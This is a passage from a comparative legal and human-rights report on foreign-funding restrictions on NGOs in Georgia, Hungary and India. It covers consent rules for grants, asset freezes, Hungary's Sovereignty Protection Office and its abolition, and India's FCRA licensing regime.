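Georgia's third measure, the April 2025 amendments to the Law on Grants, required foreign donors to get the government's approval before awarding a grant. A group that accepted an unapproved grant faced a fine of twice the grant's value.

Suppose a Danish foundation offers a Georgian group 100,000 lari to observe an election. Under the 2024 law, the group can take the money, observe the election and declare the grant afterwards. If it refuses to register, it can still do the work, and officials have to decide whether to take action against it. Under the grants law, the foundation has to submit the draft agreement to the government, and the group may not spend anything until the government approves it. An official can block the project without rejecting it by leaving the application unanswered until after polling day.

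Civil disobedience is also much harder under a consent rule. Georgian groups could ignore the transparency law together because they already had their grants. Under the grants law, embassies and foundations must first decide whether to comply, and most will not knowingly make an illegal payment. After the law passed, numerous donors stopped funding Georgian groups directly, according to the OSCE expert.

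The government told Human Rights Watch that between April 2025 and June 2026 it had received 222 applications worth about 109 million lari. It had approved 177, rejected 10 and was still considering 35. It had therefore approved about 95% of the applications it had decided, but the 35 pending ones were worth more than 44 million lari, on average nearly four times as much as those approved. Larger grants may take longer to review, and some applications may have been recent. The approval rate also leaves out projects that nobody submitted. Knowledge Café, which runs a community space, turned down money for cultural diversity activities and equipment for programming and robotics workshops because it did not want to attract the government's attention.

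The known refusals are easier to interpret. The government blocked a project, funded by the British embassy, for four groups to monitor the 2025 municipal elections. It also refused an LGBT rights organization a grant for health care and harm reduction, and the organization's director reported receiving no explanation. A decree requires grants to match the government's programme, its strategy documents and "the state's interests", and officials do not have to give detailed reasons for a refusal. The prime minister told the OSCE expert that the government approves grants without "political content". An authority that applies that criterion will tend to approve vocational training and refuse monitoring of the elections it runs.

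Parliament closed most of the remaining routes on 4 March 2026, as ICNL's *Amendments to Georgia's Law on Grants and Related Legislation* (2026) explains:

- Receiving or using a foreign grant without consent became a crime, with up to six years in prison. An organization can also face liquidation.
- Expert advice and other technical assistance can count as a grant, even when the recipient pays for it. So can a service contract, if officials decide that it is a grant in substance.
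- Money that a foreign organization sends to its own Georgian office normally needs consent too.
- Groups with unspent money from earlier grants had one month to ask for permission to use it.

The amendments also barred employees of organizations deemed to pursue a foreign power's interests from joining a political party for eight years. Two months earlier, parliament had introduced prison terms of 9 to 12 years for laundering money connected with political activity. Because the authorities can treat an unapproved grant as illicit income, a group that tried to avoid the consent rule could also face that charge.

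### The government's reasons and the Venice Commission's objections

Georgian officials defend the laws as protection against covert foreign influence. Shalva Papuashvili, the speaker of parliament, cites the Namakhvani hydropower project, which collapsed after a protest campaign and may cost Georgia $400 million in compensation to the developer. He says three NGOs funded from Brussels and elsewhere led the campaign, and that the transparency law makes such "sabotage" impossible, according to Apsny.ge's *История с Намахван-ГЭС подтдверждает, что, «закон о прозрачности» является самым грузинским законом* (2026). He also says 1.12 million people endorsed the laws by voting for the ruling party in 2024.

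Disclosure only tells voters who paid for a campaign against a power station, which they may reasonably want to know, but Papuashvili claims that the campaign could no longer happen. Two of the three groups he named have since lost much of their capacity. The authorities froze the accounts of the Social Justice Center, and the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association suspended free legal aid after the 2026 amendments.

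In February 2025 Georgia began financing NGOs from the state budget, which might have replaced some of the foreign money. According to Sputnik Грузия, Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze announced in September 2026 that the agency responsible for this funding would close by the end of the year, because he considered NGOs an artificial creation whose only purpose could be to let one state interfere in another's affairs. If he means that, no amount of disclosure could make an NGO acceptable to him. On the same day he welcomed a US Justice Department reminder about FARA as proof that Georgia was right, although the Department had stated in it that independent advocacy is a protected right.

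The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, has criticized each stage of the legislation. In its opinion on the 2024 law, it found that the restrictions did not meet the requirements of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality. The Messenger, a Georgian newspaper, quoted the Commission as saying that "merely increasing transparency" could not justify indiscriminate restrictions of fundamental rights.

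The opinion of October 2025 covered the second register, the consent rule and a new ban on foreign funding for broadcasters. According to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission publishes Opinion on the Law of Georgia*, the Commission found the foreign-agent act too imprecise and its enforcement body not independent enough. It saw no demonstrated need for a general requirement of prior approval, and no clear and objective criteria for refusing a grant. It also objected that the broadcasting ban did not distinguish money that threatens democracy from money that pays for ordinary journalism. The Commission recommended repealing the laws and improving Georgia's existing rules.

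The drafters of the 2025 act answered part of this by saying that they had tried a milder law and groups had defied it. That may explain heavier penalties for failing to disclose, but not why the government needs a veto over grants that donors are willing to declare. The ruling party refused to repeal anything. Levan Makhashvili, who chairs parliament's European integration committee, said the party had "not sought the commission's opinion", according to JAMnews' *We definitely won't repeal the laws*.

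In October 2026 the Commission published a third opinion, on the March amendments. It urged Georgia to reconsider the criminal penalties and use administrative measures with strong safeguards instead, according to The Messenger's *Venice Commission Says Georgia's New Laws Restrict Democratic Freedoms* (2026). It also warned that the rules on parties and funding made it harder for an opposition to form and survive. The Georgian authorities had declined to take part in preparing the opinion. The Commission can only advise, so none of its three opinions obliged the government to change anything.

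### Frozen accounts and the courts

One organization told Human Rights Watch that the worst measure against it was a criminal investigation rather than any of these laws. In early 2025 prosecutors began investigating the protests as "sabotage" of the state. That March the authorities froze the accounts of five groups that had given protesters legal or financial help, including by paying their fines. In August they froze the accounts of seven more, including the country's best-known election monitors, saying the groups had supported violent demonstrators. A judge justified one freeze by citing the group's purchase of 30 gas masks and protective goggles and several flags. The group said these were for staff who were monitoring or peacefully attending protests.

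As of July 2026, the authorities had not charged any of these organizations or their representatives in the investigation. A freeze does not require a conviction, and it immediately stops an organization from paying its staff. One group had raised enough money to operate until the end of 2026 but could not access it.

Investigators have also questioned people about what they told foreigners. After the BBC reported that police had used toxic agents against demonstrators, the State Security Service summoned human rights defenders who had appeared in the report. In April 2026 it questioned Ucha Nanuashvili, a former public defender, because he had given information to the OSCE expert, and made him sign a non-disclosure agreement about the interrogation.

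The combined effect on NGOs has been severe. Of 114 community organizations active in 2024, only 37 were still operating in 2025, though sharp cuts to US foreign aid that year may explain some of the loss. Of the 136 organizations in the joint Strasbourg application, 97 said they had lost some or all of their staff.

Starting in September 2025, the Anti-Corruption Bureau demanded 18 months of records, including personal data about beneficiaries, from about 100 organizations. Dozens challenged the demands in Georgian courts and lost. In March 2026 the State Audit Office took over enforcement of the grants law and the foreign-agent act. Opponents have challenged the foreign-agent act in Georgia's Constitutional Court and in the European Court of Human Rights, which also has the joint application against the 2024 law.

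Five of the groups whose accounts were frozen in August 2025 have a separate case in Strasbourg, *Social Justice Center and Others v. Georgia (no. 2)*, which was still undecided in December 2026. Human Rights Watch has asked the Court to consider whether the real purpose of the freezes was to suppress independent groups. The Court left this question of hidden purpose open in the Russian cases. A ruling in the five groups' favor may come too late to save their work. Human Rights Watch found that many groups in Azerbaijan could not resume work even after the authorities unfroze their accounts, because donors had withdrawn, staff had dispersed and funding restrictions remained.

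## Hungary: a register struck down, an investigating office, and its abolition

Hungary, unlike Georgia, belongs to the European Union, so the European Commission could take its government to court over laws on NGOs. Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, governed from 2010 to 2026 and tried three ways to pressure NGOs and newsrooms with foreign funding: a public register in 2017, an investigating office in 2023, and a 2025 bill that would have let the office sanction them. EU judges found the register unlawful, Fidesz dropped the bill, and a new parliament voted to abolish the office in 2026. The government closed no NGO under any of these measures, but they still did harm.

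### The 2017 register

The 2017 law applied to associations and foundations that received at least 7.2 million forints (about 20,800 euros) from abroad in a year. It exempted sports clubs, religious organizations and groups representing national minorities. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2020) sets out the procedure:

1. Within 15 days of reaching the threshold, the NGO notified the court that kept the register of NGOs. The court recorded it as an "organisation in receipt of support from abroad".
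2. Each year the NGO declared its foreign income. It had to name every donor who had given 500,000 forints (about 1,500 euros) or more.
3. The court sent the names of newly registered organizations to a ministry every month, and the ministry published them online.
4. The NGO put the designation on its home page and in its publications for as long as the status lasted.
5. If the NGO did not comply, a prosecutor warned it twice and then asked the court to impose a fine of between 10,000 and 900,000 forints (30 to 2,700 euros).

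This was far milder than Russia's register, to which critics compared it. Courts rather than a ministry kept the list, the label did not include the word "agent", and registered groups could still do any kind of work. An NGO also left the register once its foreign income stayed below the threshold for a year. On the Venice Commission's advice, parliament had dropped a clause under which prosecutors would have asked courts to dissolve groups that still refused to comply, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian parliament passes foreign-funded NGO transparency law*. The EU judges later found that dissolution was still possible, because the law referred prosecutors to the general rules on associations, which allow it.

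### What the EU judges objected to

The European Commission sued Hungary in February 2018, relying mainly on the EU treaties' ban on unjustified restrictions on the movement of capital, which covers cross-border donations. When a state tries to justify such a restriction, its law must also comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of association and private life. The Commission could therefore challenge Hungary's law on civil liberties grounds too.

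Hungary replied that the Commission had produced no evidence that the law had affected donations. The Court answered on 18 June 2020 that it could establish a breach by analysing the text of the law, without proof that any donor had been deterred. This helped to keep the case short. The judgment came three years after the law, while the first Russian NGOs waited almost ten years for theirs in Strasbourg.

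The government also argued that the law was neutral and necessary. Foreign funding of Hungarian civil society had risen from 68.4 billion forints in 2010 to 169.6 billion in 2015, and the government said the public had an interest in knowing where it came from. It argued that officials could monitor domestic donors more easily than foreign ones, and that disclosure would help against money laundering and terrorist financing. It also said that people who paid to influence public life should expect less privacy than others.

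The judges agreed that making NGO funding more transparent can be a legitimate aim, because some NGOs have a significant influence on public debate. They also accepted that a state may restrict money from outside the EU more than money from other member states. But they objected that Hungary had not designed its law for that aim, since it covered every organization above the threshold, whatever its work. An animal shelter that received eight million forints from a charity in Vienna would have had to register and label its leaflets, even if it had no influence on politics.

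The law's preamble further weakened Hungary's position by saying that foreign support could endanger the country's political and economic interests. The judges concluded that the law treated all foreign money as suspect on principle, and they thought the label would create distrust of the groups and deter donors. They rejected the security argument because the growth in funding did not prove a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat", and the thresholds were too low to correspond to such a threat. The law also violated the Charter rights to association, private life and data protection, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The restrictions imposed by Hungary on the financing of civil organisations* (2020).

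Justice Minister Judit Varga responded that society could legitimately expect NGOs to be open about their funding, and that the EU itself kept a transparency register of organizations that try to influence its decisions, according to the Hungarian Government's *We are committed to transparency of non-governmental organisations* (2020). The comparison is partly reasonable, since the judges did not object to disclosure as such. But the EU register covers groups because they lobby, whereas the Hungarian one covered them because of where their money came from.

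Parliament took more than ten months to repeal the law. In May 2021 it replaced the register with an act on organizations "capable of influencing public life", a phrase apparently borrowed from the judges' reasoning. The new act did not mention foreign money. It let the State Audit Office inspect associations and foundations with a balance sheet of at least 20 million forints (about 52,000 euros) and publish reports that these organizations could not challenge in court, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *LexNGO2021* (2022). The Committee, a human rights group itself subject to the act, said it covered about a thousand organizations. The auditors began in May 2022 by asking dozens of them for their accounting and cash-handling policies.

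### An office that could only publish

In December 2023, three weeks after receiving the text, parliament passed the Act on the Protection of National Sovereignty. One part of it made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, for election candidates and certain party representatives to use banned foreign money in campaigns. The other part created the Sovereignty Protection Office, which opened on 1 February 2024.

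The prime minister nominated the office's president, and the head of state appointed him for a renewable six-year term, according to Amnesty International Hungary's *Act on the Protection of National Sovereignty*. The post went to Tamás Lánczi, who was editor of *Figyelő* in 2018 when the magazine published a list of activists and intellectuals it called agents of the financier George Soros, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament votes to abolish Sovereignty Protection Office*.

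His staff looked for people and organizations that served foreign interests and might sway voters or democratic debate. They could demand any information, including personal data, pass it to other authorities and publish their conclusions. Euronews (2024) reported that Hungary's secret services had to assist them. But the office could not fine anyone, freeze an account or cancel a registration.

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) notes that the office's core activities were hard to challenge because they took the form of non-binding acts. An NGO can appeal against a fine, but the office's reports did not legally order anyone to do anything, so an administrative court had little to annul. When the Venice Commission criticized the lack of any appeal, the office replied that none was necessary because it had no investigative powers and was not a public authority, according to Hungary Today.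 The people it questioned nevertheless had a legal duty to cooperate.

The office investigated the opposition coalition's parties, the anti-corruption group Transparency International Hungary and the investigative news site Átlátszó. It also published studies that echoed Orbán's views on Ukraine, migration and the EU, and accused opposition figures, journalists, academics and NGOs of serving "foreign interests". Pro-Orbán media often promoted these studies, according to the Reuters report *Hungary's government moves to abolish Orban-era Sovereignty Protection Office* (Komuves, 2026). Human Rights Watch estimated that the government directly or indirectly controlled about 80% of Hungarian media, so many people could hear an accusation without hearing the reply.

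Átlátszó sued for damage to its reputation. The office argued that its reports were opinions, which judges could not check for truth, but the Budapest Metropolitan Court rejected that defence at first instance in December 2025. The court held that the office had falsely claimed that Átlátszó engaged in intelligence work and disinformation and got most of its money from abroad, according to Népszava's *Az Európai Unió Bíróságának a főtanácsnoka kimondta, hogy EU-s jogot sért*. The ruling bears on the whole justification for the office, which was to tell Hungarians about foreign influence, because the office had got the funding of one of its main targets wrong.

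### The argument over foreign interference

Fidesz said the act responded to real events. A commentary in Hungary Today defends it as a reaction to "well documented and large-scale foreign interference" around the 2022 election. The commentary argues that European institutions recognize only very specific kinds of threat and leave democracies exposed to others.

Critics of the office largely agreed that foreign interference can be a problem. The European Commission told the Court of Justice that it did not object to rules against foreign financing of parties and candidates. The Venice Commission accepted the new campaign-finance offence in principle, provided that parliament added exceptions and defined its terms more precisely. But the act also covered political activity in general and campaigns for social change, and the Venice Commission found that Hungary had not shown why this was necessary.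 According to the Council of Europe's *Hungary*, the Venice Commission saw no need for a separate office because courts and law enforcement already deal with such threats under rules that protect people's rights. JURIST's *Venice Commission criticizes Hungary’s recent sovereignty protection law* (2024) quotes its warning that the office could engage in "naming and shaming" without any review.

A defender of the act could fairly answer that foreign influence continues between elections, and that party finance rules do not cover a foreign-backed group that campaigns all year. A law requiring large, politically active organizations to publish their major foreign donors would address this without an office that chooses whom to accuse, and the 2020 judgment does not rule out such a law. The Hungarian office's record also weakens the defence, since it investigated the government's election opponents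 and published studies in line with the prime minister's positions.

The European Commission brought its case against the act, C-829/24, in December 2024. It argued, among other things, that the office distinguished between Hungarian and non-Hungarian interests as if Hungary were not in the EU (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-829/24*, 2025). EU citizens and organizations have treaty rights to provide services and send money across borders, and the office could treat the use of those rights as interference.

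Hungary answered that sovereignty, national identity and national security were matters for it alone. On 12 February 2026 Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General advising the judges, rejected that argument. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Kokott* (2026), she accepted that states may act against foreign lobbying, covert attempts to steer domestic debate, and disinformation. But she found that some of the office's powers went further than these aims required and that the act violated the Charter and EU data protection law. She also found it unclear whether the office had to respect lawyer-client confidentiality.

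Her opinion did not bind the judges. The office called the case a show trial and accused Brussels of protecting political actors it paid to bring a "puppet government" to power, according to Népszava's *Előre megírt, hazugságokra épülő koncepciós pert emleget a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal*. It thus made the same accusation against its critics in the EU as it made against NGOs.

### Harm without closures

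The clearest harm was to reputations. Átlátszó had to go to court to establish that it was not an intelligence operation, and the ruling came only after the accusation had circulated.

Kokott also found that the threat of an investigation, an accusatory report or criminal proceedings could lead journalists and publishers to censor themselves. The duty to help identify anonymous sources had a similar effect, since officials have good reason not to call a newsroom that may have to reveal their names. The measures also made it harder for associations to raise money and do their work. These findings concern the law's likely effects and do not show how many sources or donors withdrew.

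An EUobserver opinion piece, *The EU Commission has blinked first*, argues that Fidesz's earlier laws against NGOs continued to intimidate civil society after EU judges ruled against them. This is plausible because the government replaced the register with audits and then added the investigating office, so an NGO that had outlasted one measure could expect another.

Hungarian taxpayers funded the office, which had a budget of 6.2 billion forints in 2025, according to Telex. That was more than 800 times the foreign income that had obliged an NGO to register in 2017. The office also signed a communications contract in 2025, worth up to 1.2 billion forints, with companies owned by Gyula Balásy. The government placed state advertising with media that supported it, and independent newsrooms received none.

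### The bill of 2025

In 2025 Fidesz proposed a bill on the transparency of public life that would have given the office a new power to list organizations with foreign funding. The authorities could then have restricted their work or shut them down. According to Human Rights Watch, the bill would have imposed intrusive financial oversight on NGOs and media outlets. A report accusing a newsroom of serving foreigners could have led directly to sanctions against it.

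Critics again compared the proposal to Russia's 2012 law, and large protests followed. Reuters attributes the bill's withdrawal to the protests. Fidesz and its allies had a two-thirds majority and could have passed the bill, so the decision was political. They may not have given up the idea for good, since in April 2026 Human Rights Watch still asked the next government to remove the bill permanently from the legislative agenda.

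### The election and the abolition

The office stopped publishing its studies after 10 April 2026. Two days later the centre-right Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won the parliamentary election with a two-thirds majority. At the end of the month Lánczi claimed that Fidesz had lost because of interference by foreign intelligence services. His evidence was a quotation from a Telex article, which Telex said he had misinterpreted.

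Tisza had made abolishing the office one of its main campaign promises, and it submitted a bill to do so in early June. According to the bill, the office performed no real public function and existed to put political pressure on citizens, organizations and the media. Two weeks before the vote, Gazda (2026) reported in *Az Európai Bizottságnak bejön, hogy a Magyar-kormány kinyírta a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatalt* that the European Commission regarded the move as an important step towards restoring the rule of law.

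On 30 June parliament passed the bill by 135 votes to 44, with 6 abstentions. Fidesz and its ally KDNP did not support it. Under the law, all the office's proceedings end, Lánczi and his deputies leave without severance pay, and the Ministry of Justice takes over the assets but may not continue the work. The law was to take effect fifteen days after promulgation, but the head of state had not yet signed it when Human Rights Watch welcomed the vote in *Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026).

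The new majority had also changed media rules a week earlier. One law put public broadcasting under a board appointed by the government, the opposition and media professionals. Another banned giant political billboards, smear campaigns and political advertising outside campaign periods. The International Press Institute's *Hungary* (2026) welcomed the abolition of the office and called for a parliamentary inquiry into the office's reports and further reforms on state advertising and media ownership.

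The Institute, a press freedom organization, expects the abolition to end the EU case too. The Court of Justice had not yet ruled when Human Rights Watch wrote. If the European Commission withdraws the case, there will be no binding judgment on whether a government may set up an office of this kind. Another member state that wanted one would then have only Kokott's opinion against it.

### Why the damage stayed limited

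The EU's Court of Justice had more leverage than the court in Strasbourg, because the European Commission can ask it to fine a member state that does not comply with its judgments. Hungary had already owed a million euros a day since June 2024 for ignoring a judgment on asylum, and the EU had frozen billions in funds over its breaches of EU law.

Their weakness was that they were slow. The 2020 judgment removed the register, but the second case was still undecided more than two years after the office opened. RECLAIM, an NGO that published a legal opinion on the act, urged the European Commission to shorten the procedure and ask the judges for interim measures, which could have suspended the act while they considered it. Instead, the office kept working until the election.

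Some independent media survived. Átlátszó was still publishing and could afford to sue, and other outlets reported its victory and the office's spending. Protesters stopped the 2025 bill while Fidesz still had the votes to pass it.

The size of Tisza's majority mattered as much as its victory, because Fidesz had written the basis for the office into the constitution, which parliament can amend only with two thirds of its members. With an ordinary majority, Tisza would have needed votes from other parties to remove that provision. Lánczi's term would have run until 2030.

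## India: a renewable licence to receive foreign money

Since 1984, Indian associations have needed government registration before they take money from abroad, whereas Hungary's register and investigating office left NGOs free to accept foreign grants. Since 2011, Indian registrations have expired after five years. The government vets the association, which can then generally accept money from any foreign donor until its certificate ends, while Georgia's government vets each grant. By mid-2026, 14,449 Indian certificates were active and more than 37,000 had ended.

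### How registration works

India passed its first Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) in 1976, after foreign countries had funded election candidates, political parties and journalists. At first, voluntary associations only had to report the foreign money they received. Some failed to report it, so parliament made them register, according to the legislative history in the Supreme Court of India's *Noel Harper & Ors. versus Union of India & Anr* (2022). The present Act, passed in 2010, replaced open-ended registration with a renewable five-year certificate.

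India Code's *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010* (2010) allows an association, individual or non-profit company with a "definite cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme" to apply for a certificate to receive foreign money. Those without a certificate can ask for prior permission to take money from one donor for one purpose. Foreign sources include governments, companies, foundations and individual foreign citizens, but not the United Nations or the World Bank. A donation remains foreign even after it passes through several Indian organizations, as was also the case in Russia.

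Applicants for a certificate must not, for example, have diverted funds or broken the Act. No director or office-bearer may have a conviction or face prosecution for any offence, so a charge against one director can disqualify the organization until the case ends. Officials can also refuse a certificate based on predictions, if they think an applicant is "likely" to advocate sedition or to divert money for "undesirable purposes", or that accepting the money would probably harm the public interest or relations with a friendly state. An NGO accused of fraud can produce its accounts, but it has no comparable way to disprove a prediction.

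The government should normally decide within 90 days. If it refuses, it must record its reasons and give the applicant a copy, unless the information is exempt from disclosure under the Right to Information Act.

The government can suspend an NGO's certificate for up to 360 days while it considers cancellation. During that time the NGO cannot receive foreign money without special permission, and it needs approval to spend what it already has. The government can cancel a certificate because of a false statement in the application, a breach of the rules, or two years without "reasonable activity", or because it considers cancellation necessary in the public interest. The NGO has a right to be heard and 60 days to appeal to a High Court. After cancellation, it cannot apply for a new certificate for three years.

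These safeguards are stronger than Russia's, but they are slow. In ThePrint's *‘Designated authority’, takeover clause* (2026), Prasanna S., a Supreme Court lawyer who has handled FCRA cases, says that appeals and petitions stay pending for several years. A certificate lasts only five years, so an NGO could win its appeal after the certificate would have expired anyway.

An NGO has less protection when the government refuses to renew its licence. The Act then gives it no hearing or appeal, according to Sriram's *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026* (2026), a brief for PRS Legislative Research, an independent Indian institute. Some organizations still challenge refusals in court.

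The Act bars correspondents, columnists, cartoonists, editors, owners and publishers of registered newspapers from accepting foreign contributions. It also bars any association or company that produces audio or video news or current affairs programmes. Salaries and ordinary business payments are exempt, so a British newspaper can pay its correspondent in Delhi, but a British foundation cannot give a grant to an Indian company that makes video news. The Act does not define "current affairs", so research institutes that publish podcasts or videos on public policy risk being barred too.

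Political parties, legislators, judges and public servants face the same ban, and the government can extend it to other organizations "of a political nature". In 2020 the Supreme Court limited that phrase to organizations involved in active or party politics, according to *India* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch and seven other rights groups.

### The changes of 2020

In September 2020 parliament tightened the conditions for keeping a certificate. The government explained in the bill that foreign contributions had almost doubled between 2010 and 2019, and that many recipients had failed to file annual returns, keep proper accounts or use the money for its approved purpose. The main changes were:

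- Recipients may no longer pass foreign money to any other organization, even a registered one.
- They may spend at most 20% of it on administration, down from 50%, unless the government agrees to more.
- Foreign donations must first arrive in an account at one New Delhi branch of the State Bank of India. The NGO can then move the money to accounts elsewhere.
- Office-bearers must supply their Aadhaar number, India's national identity number.
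- The government can make inquiries before renewing a certificate, and can suspend one for twice as long as before.

The ban on transfers ended a common way of funding small groups, in which a large charity found village organizations, checked their work and shared a foreign grant with them. Many of these groups could not have written a proposal for a foreign donor, and some could not have qualified for a certificate.

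The 20% cap on administration hurts some organizations more than others. Human Rights Watch lists management salaries, rent, accounting and legal costs among the expenses that count towards it. A charity that distributes food can probably stay below the cap, while an organization whose main cost is experienced staff may struggle to.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld them

Noel Harper was a trustee of the Care and Share Charitable Trust, which ran nine schools in the slums of Vijayawada and had won a national award for child welfare. He and other trustees argued that the transfer ban was a blanket prohibition, that requiring a bank account in Delhi was arbitrary, and that the identity rule violated privacy.

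The government replied that some NGOs did little except route money to others, which made it hard to trace how the money was finally used. Each organization in the chain could also keep up to half of what it received for administration. If three organizations in a row had each kept half, only 12.5% of the original donation would have reached the fourth. This is a good reason to limit the length of a chain or its total overheads, but a weaker one for banning a single documented transfer between two registered NGOs, which officials could trace through both sets of accounts.

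On 8 April 2022 three Supreme Court judges upheld almost all the amendments but narrowed the identity rule. They held that citizens have no right to receive foreign donations and that the state could prohibit them completely, as Kanth reported in *Top Court says receiving foreign donation not absolute or vested right* (2022). They also accepted the government's account of past abuse and said it had made the strict regime "essential", a word that Mondaq's *No Inherent Right To Receive Foreign Donation* (2022) quotes from the judgment.

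The first of these reasons mattered most. The EU judges in the Hungarian case started from a freedom to send money across borders. The Indian judges recognised no such freedom, so they had much less to weigh against the state's interests. A commentary in The Leaflet, an Indian legal publication, objects that the Indian judges never examined how much funding the transfer ban would cost NGOs. *Confused and Confusing*, a critique on the legal blog Law and Other Things, also faults their reasoning on proportionality.

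Human Rights Watch argues that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to which India is a party, protects an association's right to seek and use foreign funding. In 2016, three UN special rapporteurs urged India to repeal the FCRA. The Indian government now cites the Supreme Court to support its position that foreign funding is a privilege granted by statute.

### Lapses, paperwork and disputed cancellations

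The home ministry's online portal counts every certificate by its status. Sriram dates these figures to 15 July 2026, although a footnote gives 6 May as the day of access:

| Status | Certificates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 14,449 | 27.7% |
| Cancelled | 22,498 | 43.1% |
| Expired | 15,212 | 29.2% |

Some of the 37,710 ended certificates expired, and these may belong to organizations that closed, no longer wanted foreign money or missed the deadline, as well as to some whose renewal the ministry refused. The total therefore can't be treated as a count of acts of repression.

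Most of the cancellations also date from before 2020. The government told parliament that year that it had cancelled more than 19,000 certificates between 2011 and 2019, citing missing returns, poor accounts and misuse of funds. If the portal counts the same cancellations, fewer than 3,500 came after 2019. Human Rights Watch dates the total to "the past decade", but ICNL's *India’s FCRA Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) counts from 2010, which fits the government's earlier figure better.

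The government's own account also suggests that serious crime was rare. The government mentioned criminal investigations into "dozens" of the more than 19,000 NGOs that had lost their certificates.

A missing return does not rule out a political motive, since officials who want to stop a critic can look for missing paperwork. The totals do not show whether the ministry forgave late paperwork from some groups and punished others for it. Amnesty International's *Parliament must reject proposal to extend restrictions on overseas funding for NGOs* (2026) reports that organizations working on minority rights, free expression, the environment and climate were the most affected. Amnesty has a stake in the dispute, because the authorities have acted against its Indian organization.

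Human Rights Watch names nine organizations as particular targets, including the Centre for Policy Research, a think tank; Oxfam India, an anti-poverty charity; World Vision India; and the Lawyers Collective. Two of the nine and Amnesty International India lost access to their money in different ways. Outlook Business (2026) gives the dates and reports that all three dispute the allegations against them.

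The ministry cancelled the Centre for Policy Research's certificate in 2024. The Act entitled the think tank to a hearing and an appeal, but barred it from reapplying for three years. Unless a court or the government reverses the decision, the think tank cannot regain a certificate before 2027.

Oxfam India also lost its access to foreign donations when the ministry did not renew its certificate in 2021. But it had no statutory right to a hearing first, or to the appeal that the Centre for Policy Research could bring.

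In 2020 the authorities froze the bank accounts of Amnesty International India. An organization that loses its FCRA certificate can still use donations raised in India, but a freeze, like those in Georgia, blocks that money too. Amnesty International India still had a board in 2026, and its chair, Aakar Patel, campaigned against that year's bill.

### The security case and the Financial Action Task Force

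The government says it controls foreign money to prevent terrorism and money laundering, religious conversion by inducement, and foreign attempts to steer Indian politics. Officials point to foreign-funded campaigns against coal mines, ports and nuclear plants, according to reports cited by Outlook Business.

The claims about terrorism and money laundering are the easiest to check, because an outside body, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), has assessed them. FATF is an intergovernmental organization that sets standards for combating both. India has cited FATF's recommendation on non-profit organizations as a reason for successive FCRA amendments. In it, FATF recommends measures aimed at the non-profits that terrorists might actually exploit.

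In the FATF assessment published in September 2024, India fully met 11 of the 40 recommendations and largely met 26, according to The Wire's *FATF Report Critiques India's Approach to Regulation of NGOs*. It only partially met the other three, including the one on non-profits. FATF's *India's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2024) praises India's "high-level of technical compliance" but calls for a risk-based and educative approach to non-profits.

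ICNL summarizes the detailed findings:

- India's restrictions applied to foreign-funded non-profits in general, whatever their risk of financing terrorism.
- Most sanctions were for other reasons, such as advocacy, religious activity or environmental work.
- India had identified 7,500 non-profits as "high risk", but could not show that it had chosen them for their links to terrorist financing rather than for general financial irregularities.
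- It had introduced the 2020 amendments without adequate consultation.

ICNL campaigns against the FCRA, so its choice of findings is selective, but FATF's own summary supports ICNL's main point. The assessment undermines the claim that international standards require the FCRA in its present form. FATF judged India's approach too indiscriminate, and a stricter rule for every foreign-funded NGO would not correct that. The assessment does not prove that the ministry cancelled any particular certificate for political reasons.

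An Indian official, Agarwal, seemed to accept the criticism in 2024. He said India had tried to persuade FATF that its regulation was good enough, but added, "We don't see a case for further tightening." According to Rediff's *India to Adopt Nuanced Approach for 'At Risk' NPOs*, he wanted better ways to identify which organizations were at risk. Less than two years later, the government tightened the rules for all of them.

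### The rules of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the home ministry amended the rules under the Act, without a vote in parliament. Applicants previously only had to place their work in one of the Act's five broad categories. They must now choose from 105 permitted purposes and name the states where they will work. Adding a purpose or a state requires a new application, government approval and a 300-rupee fee. Organizations that already hold a certificate must also submit these details, according to The News Minute's *Foreign Contribution Rules amended, NGOs to specify purpose and state for registration* (2026). Human Rights Watch says they have one year to comply.

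The list rules out religious work that involves "proselytization" and contemporary art with "political or ideological content". It permits teaching people about constitutional rights and civic participation only if the work is "strictly non-political in nature". Human Rights Watch concludes that this excludes all human rights advocacy, policy research and strategic litigation. That may overstate the effect, because officials could read "political" as narrowly as the Supreme Court did in 2020. But an NGO has to choose its projects before it knows how officials will read the word. Explaining to villagers how to claim a pension is probably safe, but helping them sue the district office that withheld it may not be.

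The rules also require senior staff and board members to disclose everything they have published, including in a personal capacity, and organizations to list their social media accounts. An organization cannot register if a foreigner who is not of Indian origin holds a key position, unless the government makes an exception.

To keep its certificate, an NGO must show "reasonable activity," which another new rule defines as spending at least a million rupees of foreign money over the previous two financial years. This threshold could exclude small groups that have done nothing wrong. The average recipient can easily meet it, since 13,520 organizations received 557 billion rupees between 2019 and 2022, or about 41 million each, but large recipients pull that average up. The rule also penalizes an NGO for relying less on foreign donors, although the Act is supposed to limit foreign influence.

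The rules may be vulnerable in court. Sriram argues in *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) that the ministry may have exceeded its powers. The Supreme Court has held that rules cannot widen the scope of the Act that authorises them, and parliament never approved the closed list of purposes or the limits on where an NGO may work.

### The bill on NGO property

A bill that the government introduced on 25 March 2026 would raise the cost of losing a certificate. The Act already lets an official authority take over foreign money, and property bought with it, after a cancellation. But Prasanna S. told ThePrint that the government had never enforced this provision. The bill would create a Designated Authority to do so and extend its power to certificates that expire. This would work in stages:

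1. A certificate ends because the government cancels it, the holder gives it up, or the holder has not obtained a renewal by the expiry date.
2. The Designated Authority takes provisional control of the remaining foreign funds and everything bought with them, including property that Indian donors partly paid for.
3. If the organization obtains a new or renewed certificate within a set period, it gets back what the Authority has not used.
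4. Otherwise the loss is permanent. The Authority can hand the property to a ministry or sell it, and the proceeds go to the government. It must preserve the religious character of places of worship.

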